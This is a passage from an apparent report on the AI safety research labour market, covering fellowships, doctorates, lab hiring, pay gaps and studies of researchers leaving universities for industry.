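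Finally, some researchers may have changed their vocabulary more than their work. A group that studied how to fool image classifiers in 2019 could study how to fool chatbots in 2025 and call it safety. The language model classified papers by their titles and abstracts, so a new emphasis there might move a paper into the safety category. If such relabelling contributed to the growth in safety papers, neighbouring categories should have shrunk as safety grew, and many researchers who write safety papers should have earlier papers on closely related problems. Anyone with the full list of papers could check both. Relabelling probably does not explain most of the alignment training papers, since few people were training language models to follow instructions before 2022.

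The evidence that hiring drew students into safety research would be stronger if entry had grown most where the labs recruit most. One piece of evidence for this is that Anthropic's fellowship, which often leads to a job there, seems to accept a smaller proportion of applicants than MATS does. But the fellowship also pays more than three times as much per month, before counting the housing and meals that MATS provides, and Anthropic is well known. People may apply for any of these reasons.

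### How to isolate the effect of hiring

Abarcar and Theoharides's study of Filipino nurses, which compared provinces with strong and weak ties to the United States, suggests one method. Researchers could rank computer science departments by how many of their graduates already worked at frontier labs in 2021. Students with friends and former classmates at the labs would hear about jobs there sooner, so if hiring draws students in, safety doctorates should have grown more in the higher-ranked departments as the labs expanded. ChatGPT and open models would be unlikely to explain such a difference, because they reached every department at the same time.

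Departments with many graduates at labs also tend to be famous and well funded, and may have had more professors interested in safety from the start. It would be difficult to check whether the two groups of departments had similar trends in safety research before the labs expanded, because the three conferences accepted only 31 safety papers worldwide in 2021.

A sudden fall in hiring would also make a useful comparison. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* cites a New Yorker report that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams, superalignment and AGI readiness. If job prospects matter, fewer students should then have chosen those teams' topics, compared with topics for which demand held up. But other labs may have hired the same kinds of people, and the news could have persuaded some students that safety research was more urgent.

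Comparing the people MATS admitted with those it put on its waiting list would show little about why students enter safety research, because everyone in both groups had already decided to apply. In summer 2026, MATS made 126 offers and put another 63 people on the waiting list. The two groups were presumably similar in ability, so following them for a few years would show how a fellowship affects someone's career.

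An experiment like Wiswall and Zafar's would give the clearest answer. Researchers could give a random half of new machine-learning doctoral students accurate figures on the pay, number of openings and share of applicants hired for lab safety jobs, then see whether more of that half chose safety topics. If students respond as weakly as Wiswall and Zafar's did, the experiment would need thousands of participants, and news coverage of Anthropic's salaries would reduce the difference in what the two halves know. The experiment would also have to compare safety jobs with other lab jobs, since a student who learns that both pay the same might keep her current topic.

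## Doctorates, fellowships and direct hiring as routes into safety work

Suppose lab hiring persuades a computing student to work on AI safety. If she starts a doctorate, a university gains a researcher for several years, and perhaps permanently. If she instead takes a four-month fellowship at Anthropic and then a job there, the field gains a trained researcher but no university does. She is also unlikely to join a university later, because universities seldom hire professors without doctorates.

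Lab hiring can therefore increase or reduce the number of doctoral students. High lab salaries are a reason to start a doctorate if it greatly improves a student's chances of a lab job, as the basic model assumes, but a reason to skip it if labs are just as willing to hire people without one. Similarly, Mexican teenagers had little reason to stay in school when they expected to do building work in the United States.

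### How the routes work

| Route | Length | Who supervises | Pay during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | Three to six years | A professor | Modest stipend |
| MATS | 10 weeks, then usually another 6 to 12 months | Researchers at labs, non-profits and elsewhere | $5,000 a month, then $7,680 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Anthropic researchers | $3,850 a week |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | OpenAI mentors | Monthly stipend |
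| Direct hire | No separate training | A manager | Full salary |

Doctoral applicants usually send a department their grades, references and any research they have done. Admission then depends largely on whether a professor has the time and money to take them on.

MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows in three stages. A language model first screened out applicants below a minimum standard, then scored the rest. About 600 of the 2,200 applicants went on to apply to individual mentors, who ranked them. On the main technical track, research skill made up half the score, and MATS gave experience in a distant field only 60 per cent of the weight of directly relevant experience. Students who hope to get in therefore have a reason to work on safety topics beforehand. Mentors can also set their own tests. According to MATS, the one used by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, takes about 12 hours.

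MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's own data, found that coding test scores helped predict who got in but not how highly mentors later rated their work. In three recent rounds, the information in applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in those ratings. The brain-gain model depends on some uncertainty of this kind, but the uncertainty is limited here because mentors almost never ranked the finalists with the lowest scores.

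The autumn 2026 MATS programme runs for 10 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London, and gives each fellow $8,000 a month for computing. MATS extends the fellowship for more than 80 per cent of fellows. A full year's extension pays about $92,000, more than twice the doctoral stipend assumed earlier. It brings the total to over 14 months, longer than many master's degrees, but does not lead to a qualification that a university would recognise.

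Anthropic's programme began as a six-month pilot and now lasts four months. Mentors propose projects, and fellows choose one and help shape it. Each fellow gets about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic reports that over 65 per cent of fellows have published work from their fellowship.

The first OpenAI fellowship started on 14 September 2026 and ends on 5 February 2027, so it is too early to know where its fellows will go next. Applicants had to provide references. OpenAI gives fellows computing support and credits for using its models, but no access to its internal systems, so a university group with the same funding could host much of this research.

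Someone hired straight after a first degree learns on the job. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a post by someone who quit a doctorate in AI safety in Germany, suggests joining a company as an engineer and moving gradually into research. It points out that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. Their careers show that a researcher can lead a team at a lab without a doctorate, but two unusually successful people are a poor guide to an ordinary graduate's chances.

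### What employers ask for

None of the labs' research job advertisements described earlier requires a doctorate. Anthropic's fellowship does not require a doctorate, published papers or earlier work in machine learning. OpenAI's fellowship prioritises research ability and technical judgement over credentials.

A doctorate can still help someone get a safety job at a frontier lab, because it is one of the few ways to be paid for several years while building a research record. A job advertisement lists the minimum qualifications an employer will accept, which may be well below those of the person hired. Counting the doctorates among people the labs hired would show how much the degree helps.

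Jobs for complete beginners seem scarce. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a small survey of advertisements from 2026, covered 69 jobs at eight organisations devoted to AI safety. Far more had senior titles than entry-level ones. Only 11 advertisements gave a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four. The sample includes managers and chiefs of staff as well as researchers, but the survey found a similar pattern on Anthropic's jobs page. An employer who wants four years of experience might accept a doctorate, or might want those years to be in industry.

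In late-2025 interviews, employers also told MATS that they trust a recommendation from a safety researcher they know far more than a degree. One complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". If that is typical, a doctorate under a well-known safety researcher may help a student as much as a fellowship does, while one under a professor whom nobody at the labs knows may add little. But employers said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision.

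The basic model's invented figures illustrate how strongly a fellowship can compete with a doctorate. Suppose our student has already won a fellowship place that gives her a 35 per cent chance of a lab job at $300,000, and that she would otherwise return to software at $110,000. Her expected salary would be $176,500 a year. A doctorate would have to give her a 53 per cent chance of a lab job to pay better, compared with 20 per cent if there were no fellowship.

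But very few applicants get a place. For a student with only a 2 per cent chance of one, the fellowship raises the chance she needs from a doctorate only from 20 to just under 21 per cent. On money alone, then, fellowships should draw people away from doctorates mainly if they have a place or are confident of getting one. Those may be the students universities most want to keep.

Some fellows already have a doctorate or are working towards one. MATS classed more than a quarter of its winter 2025–26 applicants as having doctoral-level education. People with doctorates can use a fellowship to leave university research, or to move into safety from physics or mathematics.

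### Where fellows go

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, has the largest set of records on fellows' employers, though no published count gives a full breakdown. Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows, a third of whom were in MATS and the rest in eight other programmes. He found that about 80 per cent were still working in AI safety. More than half of those, or over 40 per cent of the whole group, worked for non-profits.

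Less than 40 per cent were therefore doing safety work for other employers, including lab safety teams, government, universities and safety companies. The university share must be smaller than that, unless Clay counted some universities as non-profits. When a reader asked about frontier labs, he estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5 per cent, worked at a lab but not on its safety teams. He gave no figure for fellows on those teams, so his estimate does not show the total share that labs hired.

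Clay calls these results directional. He produced them quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as AI safety, without a formal definition. He thinks the profiles cover between a third and a half of the programmes' alumni, and people who left the field may have been less likely to list a fellowship on LinkedIn. At least 192 of the 647 came from policy programmes, whose alumni would not count as safety researchers here even if they stayed in the field.

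Clay's figures on repeat fellowships are more reliable because they required less judgement. About one fellow in five had done another fellowship, so the number of fellowship places overstates the number of people trained. At ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, a fifth of fellows went on to another programme. Some of them probably needed more time to find work, although a reader of Clay's post thought it natural for a career change to take six months instead of three.

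The early history of MATS is clearer than its recent years. After the spring 2024 programme, 36 fellows took part in an extension. MATS reports that within about five months of leaving, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety and 22 per cent were doing some safety work. A third were doing independent research, which can overlap with either group. A count of people moving between labs and universities would miss independent researchers, who belong to neither.

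More recently, MATS reported that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety or security. According to an advertisement for a later round, these alumni include more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute, METR and several other organisations. MATS did not count the labs separately from the non-profits and government bodies, so the figure does not show how many work at a lab.

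For its 2025 survey, MATS asked 123 of its roughly 450 former fellows whether they worked in AI safety, at a frontier lab, in government or in academia. The published results cover 106 of them. Combining the results for each cohort gives 95 per cent at an AI safety organisation and 81 per cent at a frontier lab, but the results list nothing for government or academia.

The 81 per cent cannot be the share employed by labs. If it applied to all alumni, more than 360 would work at frontier labs alone, which is hard to reconcile with the 200 or so MATS had across labs, non-profits and government. MATS does not define "frontier lab" in these results, and nearly everyone counted as working at one must also be counted under safety organisations. The results are also inconsistent because the accompanying text puts the share at safety organisations at between 50 and 80 per cent or more. The survey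 was opt-in, and its results should be treated as an upper bound, according to the analysis of MATS's data.

Labs hire a larger share of fellows from their own programmes. Over 35 per cent of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company full-time. An earlier Anthropic advertisement said that over 40 per cent had received a full-time offer. The two figures may cover different groups, but they suggest that most fellows who get an offer accept it.

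The programmes rarely mention universities in what they publish about their alumni. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 former fellows, out of more than 200, who work on risks from advanced AI. One is at Harvard, one is at Mila in Montreal, four are at government AI institutes and none is at a frontier lab. ERA picked these people to show what its alumni can achieve, so the proportions are weak evidence about the rest, but ERA evidently does not rely on academic careers to attract applicants.

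Even a small share of fellows going to universities could matter, because fellowships train so many people. If programmes train 2,000 people in 2026 and 7% end up in universities, that is 140 people, more than the roughly 130 McAleese counted in all university and student groups in 2025. However, some of these fellows would have been at a university already, and a student who returns to her department after a summer fellowship does not add to the total.

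### The argument over doctorates

Whether students should want a doctorate is a separate question from whether labs require one. For the case in favour, *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* suggests reading Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, and Adam Gleave, a safety researcher who enjoyed his own doctorate. Gleave's argument is about research leads, the people who come up with research ideas, pick the best and decide what to do when results arrive. He does not think most people who want to work on AI safety need a doctorate, and he thinks a good engineer learns faster at a company.

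Testing one research idea can take six months, so someone working alone may find out only twice a year whether an idea was good. An experienced supervisor can often see at once that an idea is weak and explain why. A student who brings a new idea every week may learn in a year what someone without a mentor would take much longer to learn. Gleave thinks students should learn to predict the judgement of several good researchers, not only their supervisor's, and a strong department has many such researchers in one building.

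Doctoral students also have some freedom to choose their problems and several years of funding, enough to attempt two or more risky projects. Engineers at labs usually carry out someone else's plan. Independent researchers can work on whatever they like, but few experienced people can spare an hour every other week to advise them.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* warns that a student might meet her supervisor just once a week, and that he may know little about her topic because his students work on so many. She also waits months or years to find out whether a project worked. The post argues that a company or non-profit usually offers more frequent contact with a manager and a team to learn from.

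Both accounts allow for about one meeting a week with a mentor. They disagree mostly about who that mentor is, and the post concedes that having a great mentor matters more than anything else about the place. The value of a doctorate therefore depends on which professors the labs have already hired away.

The post's writer also complains that an academic may invent a problem and spend years on it, while lab employees hear about safety problems as they arise. The writer thinks most papers have little effect, but accepts that fundamental research may prove useful only later. Academics also have less computing power and often cannot look inside the most advanced models. The writer regularly dropped ideas that seemed to need too much computing, but told a reader that this was a "medium-sized deal". Some research, such as work on the inner workings of small models, needs far less.

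Gleave agrees with much of this. He thinks a doctorate teaches students to predict whether a project will succeed, but that they need to learn elsewhere how to predict whether the result will matter for safety. He and the post's writer both warn about mental health. Gleave suspects some of the misery comes from open-ended research itself, in which case independent researchers and some people at non-profits would suffer from it too.

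The post also argues that a safety-minded person is more likely to add a researcher to the field by taking a doctoral place than by taking a job at a safety organisation. An organisation that loses one applicant will hire someone else who cares about safety, whereas the doctoral place might otherwise have gone to someone with no interest in it. If lab jobs make safety more popular among applicants, doctoral programmes could therefore produce more safety researchers even when universities cannot afford more places.

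Neither side has much evidence beyond its own experience. Gleave has seen people do well under mediocre supervisors, but he acknowledges that doctoral programmes select people who are already promising, which makes it hard to tell how much the training added. A fair comparison would follow applicants who narrowly won a doctoral place and those who narrowly missed one.

Employers' expectations may be moving in the doctorate's favour. Employers told MATS that they mainly want people who can run experiments quickly on an established research programme. But most of the technical organisations expected people who can open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. They also expected less demand for junior staff who carry out technical tasks. If they are right, students who start doctorates in 2026 will graduate when employers want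 the skills that Gleave thinks a doctorate teaches. These forecasts come from 23 interviews, and MATS had not checked whether its similar report from 2024 had proved accurate.

### Five years of study when time may be short

Many people in AI safety expect AI systems powerful enough to transform society within years rather than decades. If safety research done after those systems arrive comes too late, five years of training could use up much of the time available. Gleave says training as a research lead looks unattractive to anyone who thinks such systems are likely within five years, but much better to someone who expects them in ten.

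A five-year doctorate would have to make a student's later research about 1.4 times as valuable to make up for the time it takes. This assumes that her work during the doctorate is worth nothing, that she never retires, and that such systems have the same chance of arriving each year if they haven't already, with an even chance that they arrive within ten years. Under these assumptions, the doctorate takes up 29 per cent of the useful working time she can expect.

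| Even chance of arrival within | Useful time that falls in the next five years | Improvement needed if doctoral research is worth nothing | Improvement needed if it is worth half as much as work in a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 29 per cent | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 years | 50 per cent | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 years | 69 per cent | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |

The last column is the fairer test for a student who works on safety throughout her doctorate, since she is already doing research that might help. The column before it applies to someone who spends five years on an unrelated topic to gain skills. Even if the chance of arrival within three years is 50%, a doctorate on safety could be worthwhile if it doubled the value of her later research. That is a lot to expect of any training, but it is conceivable because the best researchers may be many times as productive as average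 ones.

The certainty of a forecast matters too. A student who is certain that such systems will arrive in exactly five years should not start a five-year doctorate to prepare for later work, because she would have no time left to use it. If she instead sees an even chance that they arrive within five years, she also has an even chance of graduating before they do.

The expectation that advanced AI will arrive soon could reduce the supply of safety researchers in universities even if labs paid no more than universities do. People who worry most about AI should be among the most willing to study safety on a small stipend, but they are also the most likely to decide that they cannot spare five years for a doctorate. Britain's shorter doctorates would lose fewer of them.

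### Leaving early and starting late

Starting a doctorate does not commit a student to finishing it. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is a first-person account of starting one with a plan to reconsider later, then leaving after becoming unhappy and unproductive and losing faith in the work's impact. The post recommends treating a doctorate as a trial and says that many more people should quit. It does not mention a lab offer as the reason for leaving, so it is better evidence that doctorates drive people out than that labs attract them away.

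Labs give students a financial reason to leave. A student with two years to go who could take a job now at OpenAI's lowest advertised alignment salary gives up about $510,000 before tax if she stays on a $40,000 stipend. To justify staying, the degree has to be worth that much to her in later pay, in freedom to choose her work or in the chance to become a professor. The offer may also be gone by the time she finishes if the lab changes its plans.

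Fellowships can start this process, because they bring a student to employers' attention while she is still enrolled. MATS takes doctoral students, and a student who accepts its extension of up to a year would normally have to pause her degree or fit the research into it. But a fellowship can also strengthen her place at a university. One former ERA fellow credits the programme with advancing the safety focus of an existing doctorate. PIBBSS, another of Clay's nine programmes, is aimed at people with doctoral training. Someone who takes up safety there and returns to a department immediately adds to retained supply.

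Other fellows may start a doctorate afterwards. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* advises students to try a fellowship or a job first to find out whether they need the degree. A fellowship can lead to a published paper and a strong reference, which help with doctoral applications. Pay makes it harder to start a doctorate after a job. Gleave observes that a doctoral stipend can feel like a pay rise to someone coming straight from a bachelor's degree. Someone who leaves a $295,000 job for a $40,000 stipend, however, takes an 86 per cent pay cut.

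Clay's analysis does not include the number of fellows who left a doctorate early or started one later. The same LinkedIn profiles could probably provide rough figures, since people usually list when their degrees began and ended.

Figures on graduates can understate industry hiring because they omit students who leave before finishing. Suppose 100 students start a safety doctorate, 20 leave for labs before finishing, and half of the remaining 80 go to industry when they graduate. A survey of graduates would put industry's share at 50 per cent, though industry has hired 60 of the original 100. The 20 who left early would appear only as a lower number of graduates, which a department could easily mistake for a lack of interest in the subject.

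## How many AI researchers leave universities, and how many return

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) follows 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. The sample consists of people who had published more in AI than in any other field, matched to the US Census Bureau's payroll records. A survey of graduates misses students who quit for a company, but payroll records can include them because they change employer. Some doctoral stipends don't pass through payroll, so the records still leave out some students.

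### From universities to industry

The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. "Industry" here means every employer outside higher education, so a researcher who left a university for a safety non-profit or a hospital would count. The definition of AI is also broad, and includes data science and mathematical optimisation.

Universities employed about 3,800 AI researchers around 2000 and 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry rose from 3,500 to 22,500. The number of university scientists in all fields grew by less than 75% over the same period. The brain-gain model predicts that industry's share and the number in universities will both rise when students respond strongly to the prospect of being hired. But both would also rise if AI had simply become a more popular subject. The university count also includes doctoral students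 and part-time teachers, so the number of professors may have grown much less.

The share of university AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2 per cent around 2010 to 3.4 per cent by 2021. Young researchers account for much of the increase. Those under 40 left about six times as often as older colleagues, and their annual rate rose from 4.4 to 6.6 per cent. At that rate, about half of a group would leave within ten years.

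These records count a doctoral student as a university researcher if she has published a paper and is on the university's payroll. When she graduates and joins Google, she adds to the exit rate just like a professor who resigns. Universities expect most of their students to leave, so the exit rate for people over 40, roughly 1 per cent a year, is a better guide to how often universities lose established staff.

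Akcigit and colleagues also found that after 2017, moves by under-40s to firms with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years in business rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent a year, while moves to all other employers stayed at 2.6 per cent. They connect the rise with the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which favoured companies with a lot of data and computing power. Part of the rise may come from how the group of firms was defined, because Google was founded in 1998 and reached 20 years in business in 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic were too young to be in this group.

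### First jobs after a doctorate

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) covered more people in less detail. It traced the careers of about 150,000 researchers around the world by matching people who had published at 89 computer science conferences to their online professional profiles. For those with doctorates, it recorded where they were working three years after graduating.

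| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers working in industry (Akcigit and colleagues) | 48% in 2001 | 68% in 2019 |
| University AI researchers leaving each year (Akcigit and colleagues) | 2.2% around 2010 | 3.4% in 2021 |
| The same, under 40 only (Akcigit and colleagues) | 4.4% in 2010 | 6.6% in 2021 |
| New computer science PhDs in industry (Miserocchi and colleagues) | 39% of 2005 graduates | 53% of 2020 graduates |
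| New PhDs at six large technology firms (Miserocchi and colleagues) | 5% | 11% |
| New PhDs in tenure-track jobs (Miserocchi and colleagues) | 26% | 15% |

The six firms are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

The share of new PhDs who stayed in universities fell from 61 to 47 per cent, so the number graduating had to rise by 30 per cent for universities to keep as many as before. The share who took tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship, fell more steeply, and the number graduating had to rise by 73 per cent to fill as many of those jobs. If the number of graduates doubles while the number of tenure-track jobs stays the same, the share who get one halves, even if no company makes a better offer. The fall in the tenure-track share therefore does not prove that companies took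 people whom universities wanted.

Universities seem to be losing strong candidates as well as surplus ones. Miserocchi and colleagues found that the shift from tenure-track jobs to the six firms was, if anything, slightly sharper among graduates of the top 50 departments. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) also reports that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to move.

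*Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) quotes an estimate from a model based on nearly seven million papers. Researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups differ in both age and citations, and the ratio doesn't show how many people leave. If one veteran in 2,000 moved each year, for example, one in 20 of the highly cited younger researchers would move.

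### How much one accepted paper matters

Companies may hire people who publish a lot in AI because the companies value the papers, or the same ambitious people may both publish a lot and apply to companies. Miserocchi and colleagues used records from ICLR, one of the three large machine-learning conferences described earlier, to separate these two explanations. ICLR makes every paper it receives public, along with the reviewers' scores and the decision to accept or reject it.

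Reviewers score each paper from 1 to 10. ICLR accepts most papers that average above 6.5 and rejects most that average below 5. Between those scores, the outcome depends heavily on which editor handles the paper. Two people with equally good papers can therefore get different results, and the economists compared what happened to such people afterwards.

The economists began with 18,000 people who submitted to ICLR for the first time between 2017 and 2020. The accepted authors had higher average scores and more of them had doctorates, so a simple comparison would have been unfair. They gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones, so that the two groups matched on typical scores, education, past publications and past jobs, among other things. They left out anyone already working at one of the six firms.

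Having a paper accepted raised a researcher's chance of working at one of those firms by about 3 percentage points one year after the conference, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points after two to three years. Other versions of the comparison gave estimates as low as about 2 points. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years. It was about 2 points for people who already had university jobs.

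Accepted papers still scored about 0.4 points higher on average than the reweighted rejected ones, so they may have been slightly better papers. The economists checked whether accepted authors were simply more likely to update their online profiles, and found no sign of it. Their discussion paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

The brain-gain model requires uncertainty about who will be hired, and these results offer limited evidence of it. An editor's borderline decision affects whom companies recruit, so luck plays some part and a student cannot be sure in advance where she will end up. But the effect is only a few percentage points among people who had already submitted to a top conference. The experiment does not include students still deciding whether to start a doctorate, some of whom may have no realistic chance of being hired.

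Among students and postdocs, acceptance also affected men and women differently. It made men more likely to join one of the six firms but no more likely to get a tenure-track job. Women became about 7 percentage points more likely to hold a tenure-track job one to two years later, with no lasting rise in their chance of joining one of the firms. This part of the sample included only 728 women, so the estimates for them are rough. The payroll records are consistent with this pattern, since women's share of AI researchers rose from 16 to 29 per cent in universities but only from 19 to 23 per cent in industry.

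### The pay gap

Measured in 2015 dollars, the top 1 per cent of earners among AI researchers in industry made $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, according to Akcigit and colleagues. The top 1 per cent in universities went from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap between the two groups grew fivefold, whereas among scientists in general it grew by 75 per cent. The industry figures are probably too low, because they leave out unexercised share options.

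Most people who leave a university earn far less than $1.94 million. Between 2011 and 2021, men doing AI research averaged $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 in universities. For women, the averages were $113,000 and $77,000. These averages combine people of different ages and abilities, so Akcigit and colleagues also followed individuals. Three years after moving to industry, AI researchers earned 63 per cent more than similar colleagues who had moved from one university to another. For scientists in general, the difference was 23 per cent.

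A 63 per cent pay premium gives students a much weaker reason to train than the premium assumed in the basic model. If a company paid $163,000, or 63 per cent more than a university, the student in that model would choose a doctorate only if the chance of getting the company job were nearly two in three, instead of one in five. Frontier labs' advertised pay in 2026 is closer to the model's figure than to $163,000. The payroll premium describes people who moved to employers of every kind between 2004 and 2018.

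Universities can offset part of the pay gap by offering freedom to publish. Schneier and Sanders cite research finding that industry jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20 per cent lower than jobs that forbid it. By that measure, a $163,000 job without publication is worth about as much as a $130,000 job with it, which closes roughly half the gap with a $100,000 university post. The discount makes little difference at the highest salaries, since 20 per cent off $1.94 million still leaves $1.55 million. Freedom to publish also gives universities no advantage over a lab that lets its safety researchers publish.

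Schneier and Sanders advise universities to raise stipends and postdoctoral salaries and limit the growth of pay for well-known professors, rather than compete on pay for stars. Since people under 40 leave far more often than older ones, the money for junior researchers would at least go to those most likely to leave. Limiting the growth of senior pay is riskier, because a professor who can earn five times as much elsewhere is already staying for reasons other than money and may not need much more persuading to leave.

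### What people publish after they leave

Akcigit and colleagues studied the output of researchers who had spent at least four years in universities and then at least four in industry. They again compared them with people who had moved between universities, because people who change jobs may be more ambitious, or less settled, than those who stay.

Three years after moving to industry, researchers were publishing about 65 per cent fewer papers a year than if they had followed the same path as the comparison group. They were also 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year. Their patents rose by 530 per cent, but from only about six a year for every 100 researchers. Before the move, they had each published about two papers a year. On those figures, a typical move resulted in about 1.4 fewer published papers and a third of a patent more each year.

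Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall among people who joined the six large firms. Five years later, these recruits published 57 per cent less than people who had taken tenure-track jobs. Their AI papers fell by 46 per cent and their papers in other branches of computing by 65 per cent. The economists estimate that 1,050 more AI papers would have appeared each year if the recruits had chosen universities. They warn that the estimate could be too high, because some recruits may have published more than usual to get hired and would have slowed down anyway. It could also be too low if the recruits' output would have kept rising.

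It is less clear how the quality of researchers' work changes when they leave. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six firms became more likely to write a highly cited AI paper, relative to those on the tenure track, and less likely to write a highly cited paper on anything else. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after a move to industry. The six firms have more computing power than most of the employers in the second study, which may explain part of the difference. Work that many people can use immediately also gets more citations, so a researcher could gain citations while becoming less original.

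Neither study identified safety researchers, so the estimated 65 per cent fall applies to AI researchers in general. The loss would be smaller for safety research if labs released most of their safety teams' findings. Akcigit and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that universities are well placed for long-term work on robustness, alignment and safety, which companies may neglect, but their data do not test this.

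### Evidence from after 2021

Both studies describe the market before most frontier-lab hiring. The payroll records stop in 2021, the year Anthropic was founded. The latest graduates in the study of first jobs finished in 2020. The economists checked where these graduates were working in 2023, but most had chosen an employer before ChatGPT came out.

*AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025), an article in Fortune, reports that in 2023, 70 per cent of people who completed AI-related doctorates in the United States took jobs in the private sector, compared with 20 per cent two decades earlier. Sternlicht attributes the numbers to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 70 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the 53 per cent reported for 2020 graduates, which comes from a series covering computer science worldwide. That series also started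 higher, at 39 per cent, so at least part of the apparent jump after 2020 must come from the different definitions.

Sternlicht also spoke to professors at four American universities, who disagreed about whether the offers amounted to a brain drain. Larry Birnbaum of Northwestern was trying to recruit a promising young researcher whom Google also wanted. Birnbaum asked how Northwestern could compete after Google arranged for the researcher to talk to its co-founder Sergey Brin and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, during a visit to the company.

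A star doctoral student with no work experience left the University of Chicago's computer science department for an offer in the high six figures from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The department's chair, Henry Hoffman, saw no reason to make students stay once they could get the job they wanted. Applications to the doctoral programme had risen by about 12 per cent in a few years, and the department was under pressure to hire more staff so that it could admit more students. Even if it could admit every applicant who was good enough, that increase would not make up for a large rise in departures.

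Johns Hopkins University planned to hire more than 100 tenure-track staff for a new institute for AI and data science, and it received hundreds of applications. Many people with the right training evidently still want to be professors, though the number of applications does not show how good the applicants were or how many also had lab offers.

If safety researchers left universities for industry at the overall rate in the payroll records, 3.4 per cent a year, four or five of the roughly 130 people in McAleese's university and student groups would leave each year. At the rate for people under 40, eight or nine would leave. The true rate could be much higher, because frontier labs want these researchers' skills and now pay much more than most employers did in 2021. It could also be lower among people who stay in universities because they distrust the labs. The field is so small that one professor's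 decision can noticeably change the rate from one year to the next.

### Ways of leaving

The best-known departures from universities differed widely. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, sold Google a start-up that had grown out of his research group and joined the company with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to run AI at Google's cloud business. Yann LeCun gave up full-time academic work at New York University to become the first director of AI research at Meta, then called Facebook.

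Akcigit and colleagues use these moves to illustrate a general trend. They add the example of Douglas Hanley, one of the first doctoral students any of them supervised, who left a tenured post at the University of Pittsburgh to start an AI company. All of these people left for general AI research or business, so their cases don't show what it takes to draw a safety researcher away. The cases do show that anyone counting departures needs to record whether each person resigned, took leave or went part-time, and who went with them.

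### Joint posts

Sternlicht says that before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research lab often let established academics keep their university jobs, at least part-time. These academics could go on teaching and training doctoral students while doing research for the company.

Some of the professors she interviewed had noticed no change in how common this is, but Anasse Bari of New York University thought it had become rarer because companies now offer millions of dollars for a full-time commitment. Everyone she quoted had kept a university job, so they are a poor sample for judging how many people had to choose between a university and a company.

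Payroll records point to a modest rise before that. Among AI researchers whose main job was at a university, 9.9 per cent had a second job outside higher education in 2001–2016 and 11.5 per cent in 2017–2021. Among researchers in general, the share barely changed. The share of AI researchers' earnings from second jobs also rose, from 6.3 to 7.6 per cent. Bari could still be right, since the records end before the period he described.

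The figures for second jobs leave out two large groups. The first is consultants, who usually receive their fees outside payroll. The second is people with joint posts who earn more from a company than from their university, because the records treat the highest-paid job as a person's main one. A professor who earns $150,000 from a university and $400,000 from a lab for half the week would therefore count as working in industry, even if she still supervised six students. As company pay rises, the records will show more people with joint posts as having left their universities, even though their teaching has not changed.

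A half-time joint post with a lab keeps half of a professor's time at the university if she would otherwise have left for good, but takes half of it away if she would have stayed full-time. A lab that stopped offering joint posts could therefore help or harm universities, depending on how many of its part-time professors were close to leaving their universities.

A head count of the researchers universities retain includes those who split their time between a university and a lab as fully present, while a count of full-time equivalents like McAleese's would include each of them as half. Neither count measures the risk to independence, since someone who works two days a week for Anthropic has a reason to be careful about what she publishes in her university work.

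### How many come back

According to Akcigit and colleagues, about 70 per cent of the AI researchers who left universities for industry were still in industry five years later. At most 30 per cent had returned to a university by then, and probably fewer, because some will have moved abroad or otherwise dropped out of the payroll records. Even if all 30 per cent had returned, a yearly exit rate of 3.4 per cent would mean a lasting loss of about 2.4 per cent a year.

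Leaving for industry also makes it harder to return. Universities choose professors largely by their publications, and people in industry publish far less than they used to. A researcher who has spent five years at a lab may have done excellent work that a hiring committee cannot read. Returning is likely to be easier for people who were already well known when they left, or whose employer let them publish. A researcher who returns would probably also have to accept lower pay.

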